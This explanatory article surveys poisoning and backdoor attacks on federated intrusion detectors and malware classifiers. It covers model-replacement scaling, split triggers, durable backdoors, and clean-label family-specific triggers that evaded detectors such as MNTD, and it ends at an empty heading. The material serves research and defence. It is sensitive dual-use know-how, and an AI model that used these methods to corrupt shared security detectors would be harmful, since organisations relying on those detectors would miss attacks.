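# Poisoning and Byzantine participants in federated and shared security models

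## What is a shared detector, and who can tamper with it?

A shared detector is a model or list that several parties build together to flag attacks or malicious software. The parties may be banks, hospitals, network operators or individual devices such as routers and cameras. Each contributes what it has learned about attacks and relies on the result, so each has some influence over what the others detect. In poisoning, an attacker abuses that influence by corrupting the data, labels or model updates the detector learns from, causing it to miss an attack or flag something harmless.

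Two common kinds of detector are intrusion detection systems and malware classifiers. *Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems* (2007), published by the US standards agency NIST, defines an intrusion detection system as software that automates monitoring events in a computer system or network and analysing them for signs of an incident. A network-based system examines traffic, usually where one network meets another. A host-based system monitors a single machine, including its logs, running processes and file changes. A malware classifier labels a program file as benign or malicious, or assigns it to a family of related malware.

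Both kinds long depended on signatures, which are rules that analysts write by hand, but many now learn from examples. According to *BRFID* (2026), a study of poisoning in intrusion detection, most intrusion detection systems train a classifier directly on features of network flows (records of individual connections).

A detector of this sort needs many examples, preferably labelled ones, which organisations rarely have, as Busnel and Lavaur observe in *Federated Learning and Network Security*. A bank that has never encountered a particular botnet has no traffic from which to learn to recognise it, though another bank may have plenty. Sharing the traffic itself is awkward because it can expose customers, staff and the layout of the network. Most schemes for pooling knowledge share what was learned from the traffic without sharing the traffic.

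### One round of federated learning

McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, introduced federated learning at Google, with mobile phones in mind. Many participants train one model, and their data never leave them. A server, the coordinator, combines their work. For an intrusion detector, one round runs as follows:

1. The coordinator chooses the participants for the round. With phones it draws a random sample; with a dozen companies it can include them all.
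2. It sends each of them the current model.
3. Each participant trains that model further on its own traffic, typically for a few passes over the data.
4. Each participant returns an update, the list of numbers by which it proposes to change the model.
5. The coordinator combines the updates into a new model, and the next round begins from there.

The formula in the last step is the aggregation rule. McMahan and colleagues used a weighted average, which they named Federated Averaging, or FedAvg. Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya and colleagues (2025), in *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning*, still describe it as the most widely used rule. In symbols:

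$$w_{t+1} = \sum_{k \in S_t} \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^{k}$$

Here $S_t$ is the set of participants in round $t$, $w_{t+1}^{k}$ is participant $k$'s model after local training, $n_k$ is the number of examples it was trained on, and $n$ is the total across $S_t$. Averaging the models this way is equivalent to adding the weighted average of the updates to the old model.

Suppose three companies hold 1,000, 3,000 and 6,000 flows, so their weights are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. If they return 2.0, 1.0 and 1.2 for one of the model's numbers, the new value is 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.72 = 1.22. The coordinator does the same for each of the thousands or millions of numbers in a real model.

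Averaging neural networks does not always produce a good model. McMahan and colleagues tested it on two small digit-recognition models. The average performed badly when the models had started from different random values, but it fitted the full training set better than either model alone when they had started from the same values. The second step of the round gives the participants' models the same starting values.

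The coordinator never sees the data, so it cannot check that the flows exist, that the labels are right or that a participant has counted its examples truthfully. McMahan and colleagues knew that some participants might send corrupted updates, but placed the problem outside the scope of their paper, and FedAvg offers no protection against it. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) proved that a single participant with any weight above zero can force a weighted average to any value if it knows what the others will send. In the example, the smallest company could force the result to 5.0 by returning 39.8. A coordinator that inspected the updates would notice 39.8 next to 1.0 and 1.2. It is harder to determine how much damage an attacker can do with numbers that look ordinary.

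### A few organisations or many devices

Federations come in two sizes, and the difference matters for security. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) puts a typical federation of organisations ("cross-silo") at 2 to 100 participants and a federation of devices ("cross-device") at up to ten billion. *A Field Guide to Federated Optimization* (2021) extends the cross-silo range to hundreds of organisations.

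Organisations are known to the coordinator, stay connected and usually take part in every round. When the participants are devices, the coordinator typically draws between 50 and 5,000 of them for a round, expects 5 per cent or more to drop out, and may never see the same one twice. One hostile phone among millions therefore has almost no effect, but Avent and colleagues warn that one hostile member of a ten-company federation may have enormous impact. That member can also try again in every round. However, the coordinator can keep a history of each of the ten companies, which it cannot do for devices it sees only once.

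Busnel and Lavaur place shared intrusion detection nearer to the federation of organisations, although detectors that run on individual machines could follow the device pattern. *Research in Collaborative Learning Does Not Serve Cross-Silo Federated Learning in Practice* (Kuo, Yadav and Smith, 2025) reports interviews with 21 people who had experience of federations between organisations, most of them in healthcare, finance or machine-learning research, and concludes that adoption remains limited. The interviewees talked more about awareness, cost, privacy law and whether the parties could trust one another than about algorithms. The remedies they mentioned for lack of trust were a central coordinator and legal contracts.

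### Three other channels

Organisations shared what they knew about attacks long before federated learning, and the older channels remain in daily use.

A multi-scanner service runs a submitted file through many antivirus engines and shares the verdicts. The best known is VirusTotal. Its users can comment on a file and vote on whether it is harmful. According to VirusTotal's *How it works*, the company may also pass the contents of submitted files to paying customers and antivirus partners, who use them to study new threats and build defences. The verdicts are also used as training labels. Zhu, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring and modeling the label dynamics of online anti-malware engines*, surveyed 115 academic papers that use VirusTotal. The engines often disagree, so anyone who wants a single label per file has to combine the verdicts, for instance by calling a file malicious once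 a set number of engines flag it. Attackers can submit files too, which lets them choose some of the files that get labelled, though not the labels themselves.

A threat feed is a shared stream of suspicious addresses, domains, file fingerprints or written reports. Subscribers load the entries into firewalls and monitoring tools, and in many sharing communities they also contribute entries. There may be no learning step, so a false entry can do harm as soon as subscribers load it. For example, a firewall that blocks every listed address will block a harmless one if it is on the list. Poisoning a federated model, by contrast, has no effect until training incorporates the attacker's contribution.

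Intrusion detection systems can also exchange advice. When one cannot classify an event with confidence, it sends a description to its peers and weighs their answers in its own decision. NIST's 2007 bulletin describes products that share data mostly within one organisation, often under a single vendor's console; advice networks extend this sharing to systems with different owners. The participants do not build a common model, and a dishonest one does damage by giving false answers. Each system therefore needs a way to decide how much weight to give each peer's answers, usually a reputation score, which is a running estimate of how reliable that peer has been.

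### What attackers control and what they want

In a poisoning attack, the attacker corrupts a detector while it is still learning. In evasion, which is better known, the attacker disguises an input to get past a finished model. NIST (2025) describes a case of evasion in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. Among 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing-page detector had marked as uncertain, researchers found 100 that attackers had altered to fool it, mostly by cropping, masking or blurring images. Each disguise works only for the input that carries it, whereas poisoning can make disguises unnecessary. If a shared detector has learned that a certain botnet's traffic is normal, that traffic passes unaltered at every site that uses the detector.

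The two can also work together. In a backdoor attack, the poisoned model is wrong on inputs the attacker chooses and accurate elsewhere. Often the attacker trains the model to respond to a small mark and later adds that mark to an input, which requires control during both training and use. Avent and colleagues describe a form that needs no mark, in which an image classifier learns to misclassify every green car. The equivalent for a malware classifier would be learning to label a whole family of malware as benign.

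The earliest known poisoning attack, which NIST dates to 2006, targeted a security product. Researchers fed fake suspicious traffic to a system that generated signatures for computer worms, which made the signatures useless.

The table sets out the main possibilities for a shared detector. The rows give what the attacker controls and the columns give the aim.

| Attacker controls | General degradation | Blindness to one attack or family | False alarms on harmless files or traffic |
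|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic a participant observes | Misleading traffic spoils what the model learns | Attack traffic enters the training data as normal activity | Attack samples carry features of legitimate ones |
| A participant's labels | Many labels flipped at random | One family marked "benign" | Chosen harmless files marked "malicious" |
| A participant's whole update | Arbitrary numbers drag the average away | An update hides one family and resembles honest updates otherwise | An update teaches the model to flag chosen inputs |
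| Many identities | False participants outweigh honest ones | Several modest updates replace one conspicuous one | Coordinated votes or reports against a harmless file or address |

The top row requires the least access. The attacker only has to send the participant traffic or infect something on its network, without touching its software. Researchers have used this route to plant a backdoor in a detector for household devices. An attacker who controls the labels can carry out label flipping, the simplest form of poisoning. Controlling the whole update is more powerful than either, since bad data and bad labels can affect the shared model only through the update they produce. Avent and colleagues point out that a defence that withstands arbitrary updates therefore also withstands poisoned data. They add that such a defence may guard against more than it needs to.

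The bottom row is the Sybil attack, in which one attacker poses as many participants. It is unlikely to succeed in a federation of ten banks that have signed contracts with each other, but much more likely to succeed where anyone can open an account and vote.

Of the aims in the columns, general degradation is the easiest to detect because, as NIST notes, it usually shows up in ordinary measures such as accuracy. A detector that has stopped recognizing a single family may score as well as before on everything else, and a test set with no examples of that family will not reveal the gap. False alarms can serve either a narrow purpose, such as getting a competitor's program blocked, or a broad one. In one early attack on spam filters, researchers filled spam with words common in legitimate mail, and the filters began to reject the legitimate mail. Busnel and Lavaur mention alert fatigue as a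 possible goal, in which analysts who see too many false alarms stop looking closely at the real ones. The columns overlap, since an attack on a feature that appears in all traffic degrades the model generally, whatever the attacker intended.

Two features of federated learning help the attacker. Every participant receives the current model, so a hostile one can inspect what it is attacking. One that takes part in every round can also watch the effect of its last update and adjust the next. An adaptive attacker goes further and designs the attack around the defence. Published evaluations do not always include adaptive attacks. *SecureDyn-FL* (2026), which proposes a federated detector for Internet-of-Things networks, acknowledges that advanced adaptive attacks exist but tests only conventional ones, to allow comparison with earlier work. Its results are therefore much less informative about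 adaptive attacks than about conventional ones.

Most of this research also assumes the coordinator is honest, or at worst curious about the participants' data. A hostile coordinator could change the model directly.

### Byzantine participants

The literature calls a participant that may send anything "Byzantine". The term comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, a 1982 paper by Lamport, Shostak and Pease on computers that must cooperate although some of them are faulty. The paper imagines generals camped around a city who must agree on a plan and can communicate only by messenger. Some are traitors, who "may do anything they wish", including telling different colleagues different things. With ordinary messages, the loyal generals can be sure of agreement only if they make up more than two-thirds of the total, so one traitor among three generals can prevent it. Lamport first made the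 generals Albanian, thinking nobody in so closed a country would object, but changed them to Byzantine after a colleague pointed out that Albanians also live elsewhere.

Blanchard and colleagues brought the term "Byzantine" into machine learning in 2017. In a federation with one reliable coordinator, everybody receives the same model, so agreement is automatic and the two-thirds threshold does not carry over directly. The federation must still meet the other requirement that Lamport and colleagues set, that a few traitors must not be able to make the loyal generals adopt a bad plan. They called this condition hard to formalise, since it requires saying precisely what a bad plan is, and did not attempt it. Formalising it is no easier for an intrusion detector whose honest participants see quite different traffic from one another.

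A participant can be Byzantine without being malicious. Blanchard and colleagues include stalled processes and biased samples among the causes, and a misconfigured sensor may well produce the same strange update as one an attacker controls.

Malice deserves more weight in security models, though, than it gets in most applications of federated learning. A company installs an intrusion detector because it expects people to break in, and NIST's bulletin warns that attackers often target detectors to stop them from noticing an attack. If an intruder takes over the machine on which a participant trains, they also gain that participant's influence over the shared model. The contracts that Kuo and colleagues heard about offer limited help, because they bind the member organisation, not an intruder in its network. The sites under the heaviest attack have the most useful training data for the others,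 but they are also the most likely to have an intruder.

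## How can infected devices teach a shared intrusion detector to ignore an attack?

An intruder can corrupt a participant's training without taking over the machine that runs it. Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues (2020), in *Poisoning Attacks on Federated Learning-based IoT Intrusion Detection System*, demonstrated this on a detector for household devices such as cameras, smart plugs and weather stations. Their attacker controls some of the devices and nothing else. The gateways that train the detector are not compromised, but the shared model still learns to treat malware traffic as normal.

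The target was DÏoT, a detector that several of the same researchers had published a year earlier. Each home has a security gateway that is also its WiFi router, so all the devices' traffic passes through it. For each type of device, the gateway trains a small neural network on sequences of packets, and a coordinator combines the gateways' networks with FedAvg. DÏoT is an anomaly detector. It learns what normal traffic looks like and raises an alarm when a sequence does not fit, so it can catch malware that nobody has seen before. But nobody labels the training data, so whatever a device sends counts as normal unless the current model flags it.

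An infected device exploits that gap by mixing a little traffic from Mirai into its usual traffic. Mirai is malware that takes over household devices and uses them to flood targets with traffic. If the share of Mirai traffic is small enough, the gateway raises no alarm and trains on the mixture. Its update then moves the model towards treating Mirai's packet sequences as normal, and the coordinator averages that change into the model that every home receives. The attack traffic itself triggers the backdoor, so the attacker doesn't need to add a special marker.

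Honest gateways dilute the error but do not directly correct it, because they have no examples of Mirai labelled as an attack from which the model could learn to reject it. This is probably why the attack needs only a minority of gateways.

Nguyen and colleagues describe the strength of the attack with two ratios, the poisoned data rate (PDR) and the poisoned model rate (PMR):

$$\text{PDR} = \frac{|D_A|}{|D_i|} \qquad\qquad \text{PMR} = \frac{m}{n}$$

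Here $D_A$ is the malicious traffic that an infected device adds at gateway $i$, $D_i$ is the normal traffic there, $m$ is the number of gateways with an infected device and $n$ is the total number of gateways. The first ratio is malicious traffic to normal traffic, not to total traffic. A gateway with 3,000 normal packets and a poisoned data rate of 20 per cent therefore trains on 600 Mirai packets, which are one-sixth of its 3,600 training packets. If 100 gateways each have 3,000 normal packets and 25 of them have an infected device poisoning at this rate, Mirai makes up just under 5 per cent of the federation's training data.

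### What got through and what did not

The normal traffic came from 46 real devices, 18 in a smart home dataset and 28 in an office dataset. A third dataset held traffic from five devices infected with Mirai and covered 13 kinds of activity, including infection, scanning and several types of flood. Nguyen and colleagues sorted the normal traffic into 24 device types and divided each type's traffic among simulated gateways, using 100 gateways in the main experiments. Each gateway received about 3,000 packets, or roughly two hours of traffic according to the conference slides, *Poisoning Attacks on Federated Learning-based Intrusion Detection System* (2020).

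The researchers first measured how much Mirai traffic DÏoT itself would let through. They added increasing amounts of malicious data to 7,688 stretches of traffic from five device types until the detector raised an alarm. On average, this happened at a poisoned data rate of about 37 per cent.

They then ran the whole attack on data from a weather station. Infected devices behind five of the 100 gateways were too few for the attack to succeed. With infected devices behind 20 gateways and a poisoned data rate of 35 per cent, the attack success rate reached 100 per cent, meaning the shared model accepted all the Mirai traffic. The model also accepted all the normal traffic, so a test on normal traffic would not have revealed the attack.

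The first of two defences at the coordinator sorts the gateways' models into two clusters by their distances from one another and discards the smaller cluster. With 25 poisoned models and 75 honest ones, it failed at a poisoned data rate of 20 per cent, and the attack success rate reached 100 per cent after three rounds. At 30 per cent, the poisoned models differed enough from the honest ones for the clustering to remove them. The coordinator's check was thus stricter than the gateway's own detector and left the attacker a fairly narrow range of poisoned data rates, which Nguyen and colleagues put at between 10 and 20 per cent.

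The second defence, clipping with noise, limits the size of each update and adds random numbers to the average. The attack still reached 100 per cent success after four rounds at poisoned data rates of 20 per cent or more. At the highest noise level, accuracy on normal traffic fell to 94.2 per cent, so the detector would have flagged nearly 6 per cent of normal samples, causing a great many false alarms for devices that communicate all day.

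The attack's weakness is that it needs infected devices behind a fifth or a quarter of the gateways, or at least 20,000 homes in a federation of 100,000. The slides mention a Mirai attack involving more than 145,000 devices, so a botnet can be large enough. However, the infections would have to be concentrated among the federation's members and in one type of device, because DÏoT trains a separate model for each type. The clustering may also work less well in practice than in the simulation, where all the gateways held slices of the same recordings. Honest models from real homes would probably differ more, making poisoned ones harder to pick out.

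### When the attacker controls the participant

An attacker who has taken over the gateway itself can send any update. Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018) showed in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* that one such participant can replace the shared model in a single round. Their method, which they called model replacement, follows from the FedAvg formula.

With ten participants of equal weight, FedAvg adds one-tenth of each update to the current model:

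$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \frac{1}{10}\sum_{k=1}^{10} u_k$$

where $u_k = w_{t+1}^{k} - w_t$ is the update from participant $k$. Suppose participant 10 has trained a backdoored model $x$ and wants it to become the next shared model. If it sends the plain difference, $x - w_t$, averaging shrinks the change to a tenth of its size. To find what it has to send instead, put $x$ in place of $w_{t+1}$ and solve for $u_{10}$:

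$$u_{10} = 10\,(x - w_t) - \sum_{k=1}^{9} u_k$$

The attacker does not know the nine honest updates. Late in training, though, they reflect the peculiarities of each participant's data and largely cancel out, so their sum is close to zero:

$$u_{10} \approx 10\,(x - w_t)$$

Suppose an attacker wants to raise one number in the model from 1.00 to 1.30. An unscaled update of 0.30 raises it only to 1.03. An update of 3.00 raises it to 1.30, or to 1.305 if the honest updates add up to 0.05. In general, the attacker divides the change it wants by its weight in the average, here one tenth. Bagdasaryan and colleagues used a factor of 100 in their experiments, where the coordinator applied only part of the average in each round.

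Their main image test had 100 participants, and the coordinator drew ten at random each round. A single attacker in a single round immediately raised the attack success rate to almost 100 per cent without changing accuracy on other images. Poisoned data without scaling failed to plant the backdoor in one round. Over many rounds, model replacement by an attacker controlling 1 per cent of participants worked as well as data poisoning by one controlling 20 per cent. That 20 per cent is close to the share that Nguyen and colleagues needed, although the tasks are too different for an exact comparison.

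The factor of ten also makes the attack easier to detect. Honest updates are small late in training, so a coordinator that measures the length of each update will see one far longer than the rest. Bagdasaryan and colleagues expected this check to help little, because honest participants with unusual data also send unusual updates, and because secure aggregation reveals only the sum of the updates, so the coordinator cannot measure individual ones. They also showed that an attacker can train its model to look ordinary to a known detector.

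*Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026), by contrast, treats model replacement as less realistic than gradual poisoning over several rounds. That seems right for a small federation whose coordinator sees every update. The gateways in the DÏoT attack train normally on slightly poisoned data and never scale their updates, so the coordinator has no outsized update to find.

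### Splitting the trigger among attackers

Several attackers might share the work if one alone would stand out. In *DBA*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2020) divided a trigger, the mark that activates a backdoor, into four pieces and gave one to each of four hostile participants. Each trained only on its own piece, but the shared model responded to the whole trigger. On handwritten digits, the attack success rate 50 rounds later was 89 per cent, compared with 21 per cent when one attacker had used the complete trigger. Many later papers took this to mean that splitting a trigger makes a backdoor stronger and harder to remove.

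The comparison is flawed because the split attack used four attackers and the ordinary attack used one, so either the splitting or the extra attackers could explain the difference. Lian, Zeng and Wang (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 19 studies of distributed backdoors and found that none had compared a split trigger with a complete one delivered by the same attackers. They carried out 875 training runs designed to separate the two effects.

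Most of the advantage came from the extra attackers. Adding them raised the attack success rate in every repetition, by averages of 7.5 to 83.4 percentage points depending on the set-up. Splitting the trigger among the same attackers changed the rate by between −16.5 and +18.5 points when the split and complete triggers were tuned equally. Lian and colleagues also recreated the single-round version of the original experiment on small colour photographs, followed by 100 honest rounds. After those rounds, four attackers with one piece each had a success rate 8.5 points higher than a single attacker, close to what Xie and colleagues had reported. Four attackers with the complete trigger had a rate 22.8 points higher than the single attacker, and a lone attacker who attacked four times came within 6.1 points of them.

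Splitting the trigger worked better than using the complete one on three datasets when the pieces were in the corners of the image, but it brought no consistent gain with the compact layout of the original attack. In models trained on the split trigger, a single piece typically achieved 86 per cent of the success of the full trigger, compared with 19 per cent in models trained on the complete one. A defender who finds the full trigger and confirms that it no longer works may therefore leave working pieces behind.

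All of these runs used images. Xie and colleagues also tested loan records, which are closer to network flows because they are tables of features, but with the same unequal numbers of attackers. It is still unclear whether splitting helps an attack on an intrusion detector. The effect of the number of attackers is easier to apply to intrusion detectors, and it agrees with the DÏoT experiment, where the attack failed with five affected gateways and succeeded with 20.

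### Why some backdoors fade

A backdoor is stored in the same numbers as everything else the model has learned, so it can fade as honest participants keep changing those numbers after the attacker has left. *Neurotoxin* (Zhang, Panda and colleagues, 2022) explains this fading with a simplified model in which the backdoor depends on a single number. If honest training also uses that number, each round may push it back, but the backdoor can last a long time if honest training hardly changes the number.

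Their attack therefore changes only the numbers in the model that honest participants change least. In a test of next-word prediction for messages, an ordinary backdoor's success rate fell below 50 per cent 11 rounds after the attacker stopped, and the backdoor had vanished after 24. The new backdoor stayed above 50 per cent for 67 rounds.

Timing has a similar effect. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that backdoors planted early, when participants' updates were large and pointed the same way, soon disappeared. Backdoors planted after the first 1,000 of 10,000 rounds, as the model was converging, tended to last a long time. Backdoors also seemed to fade faster when they resembled honest data. One that relied on green cars did worse than one that relied on cars in front of a striped wall, perhaps because other participants had more pictures resembling the green cars.

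Later attacks last longer still. In *Beyond Traditional Threats*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) gave attackers overlapping combinations of trigger pieces. On traffic signs, the attack's success rate 120 rounds after it ended was more than 50 points above that of earlier methods. But the scheme needs 14 hostile participants, and when Lian and colleagues gave 14 attackers the complete trigger instead, the combinations did better by at most 9.1 points after 100 honest rounds. In *Enhancing the Effectiveness and Durability of Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025), which also tested on images, the backdoor stayed strong after the attackers left after round 400, while two older backdoors gradually weakened.

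Cleaning infected devices stops the poisoning but does not remove what the model has already learned, so what else an operator must do depends on how long that learning persists. Nguyen and colleagues did not test how quickly DÏoT would recover. Mirai's traffic looks little like a healthy weather station's, so by Zhang and colleagues' reasoning, honest training might be slow to overwrite what the model learned from the poisoning.

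### Newer results on network traffic

Most research on durable and distributed backdoors uses pictures or text, but a few recent studies use network data. In *PCAP-Backdoor* (2025), the attacker added trigger packets to the traffic of household and industrial devices. After the attacker altered only 2 per cent of the training data, the detector classified attack traffic as harmless in 97 per cent of cases when the trigger was present. The 2 per cent is a share of the training data, not of the participants in a federation, where averaging with honest updates would probably weaken the effect. The result still shows that a pattern of packets can serve as a trigger, much as a patch of pixels does in an image.

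In *When Does Trust Help?*, Tusar and Sazid (2026) tested a federation of ten participants on three public collections of network flows, repeating each experiment six times. The hostile participants, usually two, added a fixed amount (the trigger) to several features of attack flows and labelled those flows benign. With a large trigger on CSE-CIC-IDS2018, a widely used collection with 13 classes of traffic, the attack success rate was between 93 and 97 per cent under plain FedAvg and each defence in the main comparison. The detector with the best macro-F1 classified 92 per cent of all flows correctly, even though the backdoor worked 97 per cent of the time.

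The size of the trigger mattered more than the choice of defence. At a tenth of that size, the attack succeeded 40 per cent of the time under FedAvg and 10 per cent under the best defence. At two-fifths, the success rate was close to 100 per cent under every defence. With a medium trigger, one hostile participant out of ten was enough for the attack to succeed 84 per cent of the time under FedAvg.

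Tusar and Sazid changed numbers in a table of features, whereas Nguyen and colleagues used recorded packets from real malware. An attacker on a real network would have to produce traffic that had the changed features and still carried out the attack, which may be hard when several features must shift a lot at once. The results also varied by dataset. On NF-UNSW-NB15-v2, in which 96 per cent of flows are benign, the defences cut the large trigger's success rate from almost 100 per cent to between 40 and 59 per cent. In *PVBRF-ID* (2026), a study of oilfield networks, the success rate was 100 per cent under FedAvg and about 5 per cent under another aggregation rule.

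The main findings from 2018 and 2020 still hold in light of the newer work, but their exact numbers do not. The arithmetic behind model replacement applies wherever a coordinator takes a plain average, though limiting the size of updates makes the attack much weaker. The DÏoT experiment covers a case that Tusar and Sazid do not, in which every participant is honest and the attacker only supplies traffic. Its threshold of roughly a fifth of the gateways applies to one detector and one kind of data, and should not be used as a safety margin for others.

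Some evaluations would miss a backdoor. *FLIFRA*, by Anley, Genovese and colleagues, proposes a defence for federated detectors and describes an attacker who wants to plant a hidden backdoor. It reports the detector's overall accuracy, precision and similar scores, but no attack success rate. With a tenth of the participants poisoned, the defence reaches an F1 score of about 98 per cent on CIC-IDS2018, but a working backdoor could leave that score unchanged.

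## Can a malware classifier be taught to miss one family?

A malware classifier can learn to miss one family, at least when a company trains it centrally on files that outsiders submit. The best evidence comes from Android apps, where about 100 poisoned files in a training set of 100,000 made the classifier miss most samples of a chosen family. It misses only samples that carry the attacker's trigger, so it still catches older ones already in circulation. The same attack is less certain to work in a federation.

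### What is different about files

A program altered carelessly may not start, whereas an image with a few changed pixels is still an image. To backdoor a malware classifier, an attacker must alter both the harmless files that poison the training data and the malware that later exploits the backdoor. The harmless files must stay harmless, and the malware must still do its damage.

Most of the classifiers in this research work from a list of features, such as counts, sizes and yes-or-no flags for things like whether an app requests a certain permission. The attacker chooses a set of feature values as the trigger and then has to produce real files that have them. In *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers*, Severi, Meyer and colleagues (2020) found that this requirement severely limits the attacker. Their main dataset, EMBER, describes each Windows program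 by 2,351 features. Most come from hashing, which sorts an open-ended set of items, such as the text strings in a program, into a fixed number of counters. It is very hard to work out which change to a file would produce a given counter value. The researchers could edit only 35 features directly, and 17 remained after they dropped those that depended on one another.

An attacker can change more features in Android apps. In *Jigsaw Puzzle*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2022) used 10,000 features and found code in harmless apps that would produce 2,171 of them. Inserting such code often changed other features too.

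The attacker also has limited control over labels. Security companies often train on files from multi-scanner services, where an attacker can submit files but cannot choose their labels without fooling the antivirus engines. Researchers call an attack under this restriction "clean-label". The attacker poisons the training data with harmless files that are correctly labeled "benign".

An attacker can poison a malware classifier without mislabeling any files. If the attacker puts the same combination of features into enough harmless files, the classifier learns to treat that combination as evidence that a file is harmless. The attacker then adds the combination to malware. Checking the labels of the poisoned files would not reveal the attack.

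### Using explanations to choose a trigger

Severi and colleagues chose their trigger with SHAP, a method for explaining a model's decisions. SHAP divides the classifier's score for a file among the file's features:

$$s = \phi_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{M} \phi_j$$

Here $s$ is the score, $\phi_0$ is a baseline, $M$ is the number of features and $\phi_j$ is the contribution of feature $j$. A positive contribution points towards malware and a negative one towards a harmless file. The formula $1/(1+e^{-s})$ turns the score into a probability of malware. Suppose a malicious file scores 2.0, a probability of 88 per cent. If a trigger lowers the contributions of eight features by 0.6 each, the score falls to −2.8 and the probability to 6 per cent. Poisoning strengthens the link between the trigger's features and harmless files.

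The researchers compared two kinds of trigger. One combined the most influential features with values that gave the classifier little evidence either way, so a modest number of poisoned files could outweigh what it had learned. The other used combinations found in real harmless files, so the poisoned files were hard to distinguish from them.

EMBER's training set holds 600,000 labelled files, half of them malicious. The attacker poisoned 6,000 files, or 1 per cent of the set, and could choose any eight features for the trigger. The best conspicuous trigger made a classifier built from decision trees miss more than 97 per cent of the malware it recognised when trained on clean data. Accuracy on files without the trigger changed by less than 0.1 per cent on average, and false alarms barely rose. A neural network was harder to fool and needed a larger trigger. It still caught about 5 per cent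 of the malware carrying a 32-feature trigger.

The attack succeeded less often when it used only the 17 features that the researchers could edit. At the same 1 per cent poisoning rate, the best conspicuous trigger got malware past the decision trees about 44 per cent of the time and the blended trigger about 17 per cent. When the researchers altered real files, the harmless programs all kept their benign label, but only 61 to 66 per cent of the malware still worked. Severi and colleagues also tested PDFs and Android apps, again using only changes that should leave the file working. The attack succeeded 79 per cent of the time on PDFs with 1.5 per cent of the training data poisoned, and 57 per cent of the time on Android apps with 2 per cent poisoned.

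They tried three ways of filtering the Windows training data. An isolation forest, which flags points that are easy to separate from the rest, removed all 6,000 files with a conspicuous trigger. It also discarded between 11,000 and 15,500 of roughly 300,000 harmless files. It found at most 204 of the 6,000 files with the blended trigger. A clustering method missed more than a third of the poison in every test and discarded at least 93,000 harmless files. The third filter, spectral signatures, discarded 45,000 harmless files each time but cut the blended trigger's success against the neural network from 15 to 3 per cent.

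In the tests with editable features, the more effective attacks were easier to filter out. In a later replication, *PBP* (Nguyen, Tran and colleagues, 2024) found that even a clean neural network classified almost 90 per cent of malware with the blended trigger as benign. Poisoning therefore accounted for only a small part of the final success rate in this set-up.

### Protecting only the attacker's own malware

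A backdoor that any malware can use is more than most attackers need. Yang and colleagues argued that malware authors have little reason to protect anyone's work but their own, and that a narrower backdoor might be harder to detect. Their trigger has to meet three conditions in the poisoned classifier:

- Malware from the chosen family is classified as benign when it carries the trigger.
- Other malware is still classified as malicious when it carries the trigger.
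- Harmless files with the trigger remain benign.

Samples from one malware family usually share code and behavior, and therefore features. Yang and colleagues trained a trigger to work in combination with those shared features. The two together should change the classifier's verdict, but neither should be enough alone.

They tested the attack on 134,759 harmless and 14,775 malicious Android apps from 2015 and 2016, covering 400 malware families. The classifier was a small neural network trained on two-thirds of the apps. They poisoned 0.1 per cent of the training set, a tenth of the rate in Severi and colleagues' main tests, using only harmless apps with correct labels. Five of the ten families they tried show the range of results:

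| Protected family | Samples | Success on that family | Success on other malware |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Leadbolt | 210 | 92.7% | 8.7% |
| Airpush | 1,021 | 74.2% | 12.3% |
| Mobisec | 48 | 97.9% | 23.4% |
| Tencentprotect | 142 | 95.4% | 50.0% |
| Cussul | 117 | 91.6% | 66.3% |

The last column shows how often the trigger unintentionally hid malware from other families. This happened most often when the attacker's family resembled the rest, as Cussul did, because it had less of a distinctive pattern for the trigger to complete. On files without the trigger, the poisoned classifier's F1 score was between 0.923 and 0.928, compared with 0.926 for the clean one. The poisoned classifier wrongly flagged fewer than one in 1,000 harmless apps carrying the trigger.

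Those figures come from changing numbers in the feature table. When the researchers used only features they could produce with real code, and included that code's side effects, the attack succeeded on 92.5 per cent of Mobisec samples, 92.0 per cent of Tencentprotect and 79.1 per cent of Leadbolt. When the attacker had only a tenth of the training data, the success rate stayed at 95 per cent for Mobisec but fell to 49 per cent for Tencentprotect.

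A defender may already have older samples of the family, correctly labelled as malware. Yang and colleagues added about two-thirds of a family's samples to the training set with correct labels, and the attack still succeeded at least 88 per cent of the time on the three families they tried. The older samples do not carry the trigger, so they do not contradict what the model learns about it from the poisoned files.

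### Why the narrower backdoor is harder to find

Since ordinary testing misses both kinds of backdoor, specialised detectors search for the trigger or its effects. A defender who guesses the features of a universal trigger can try them on almost any malware and see the verdict change. If the trigger works for only one family, the defender also has to test it on that family. The Leadbolt trigger, for example, works less than a tenth of the time on other malware.

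The strongest detector in Yang and colleagues' tests was MNTD, which examines models after training. The defender trains thousands of small models, half of them with random backdoors, then trains another classifier to tell the two groups apart by their outputs. The usual measure of such a detector is the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that it rates a randomly chosen backdoored model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

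MNTD scored 0.919 against Severi and colleagues' blended trigger on Windows files and 0.960 against a universal trigger on the Android data. Against the one-family triggers it never exceeded 0.566, and it did no better when the researchers gave it the exact list of features they could produce with real code. STRIP, which mixes a suspect file's features with those of other files and checks whether the verdict stays unusually steady, scored 0.801 against the universal trigger and below 0.5 against the one-family triggers. The detectors Activation Clustering and Neural Cleanse also failed.

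Selectivity cannot fully explain why the backdoors escaped detection, since the Cussul backdoor escaped MNTD even though its trigger worked on two-thirds of other malware. Yang and colleagues point out that several of the defences were designed for images, or for models with many classes, and are poorly suited to sparse yes-or-no features. The narrow trigger could also use any feature, which gave the defender more combinations to search.

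Defenders could scan for a backdoor one family at a time, though an attacker could respond by splitting a family into smaller groups and giving each its own trigger. Yang and colleagues also suggest removing features that distinguish individual families. This would make a selective trigger harder to build, but it might also remove evidence useful to the classifier.

### Repairing a finished classifier

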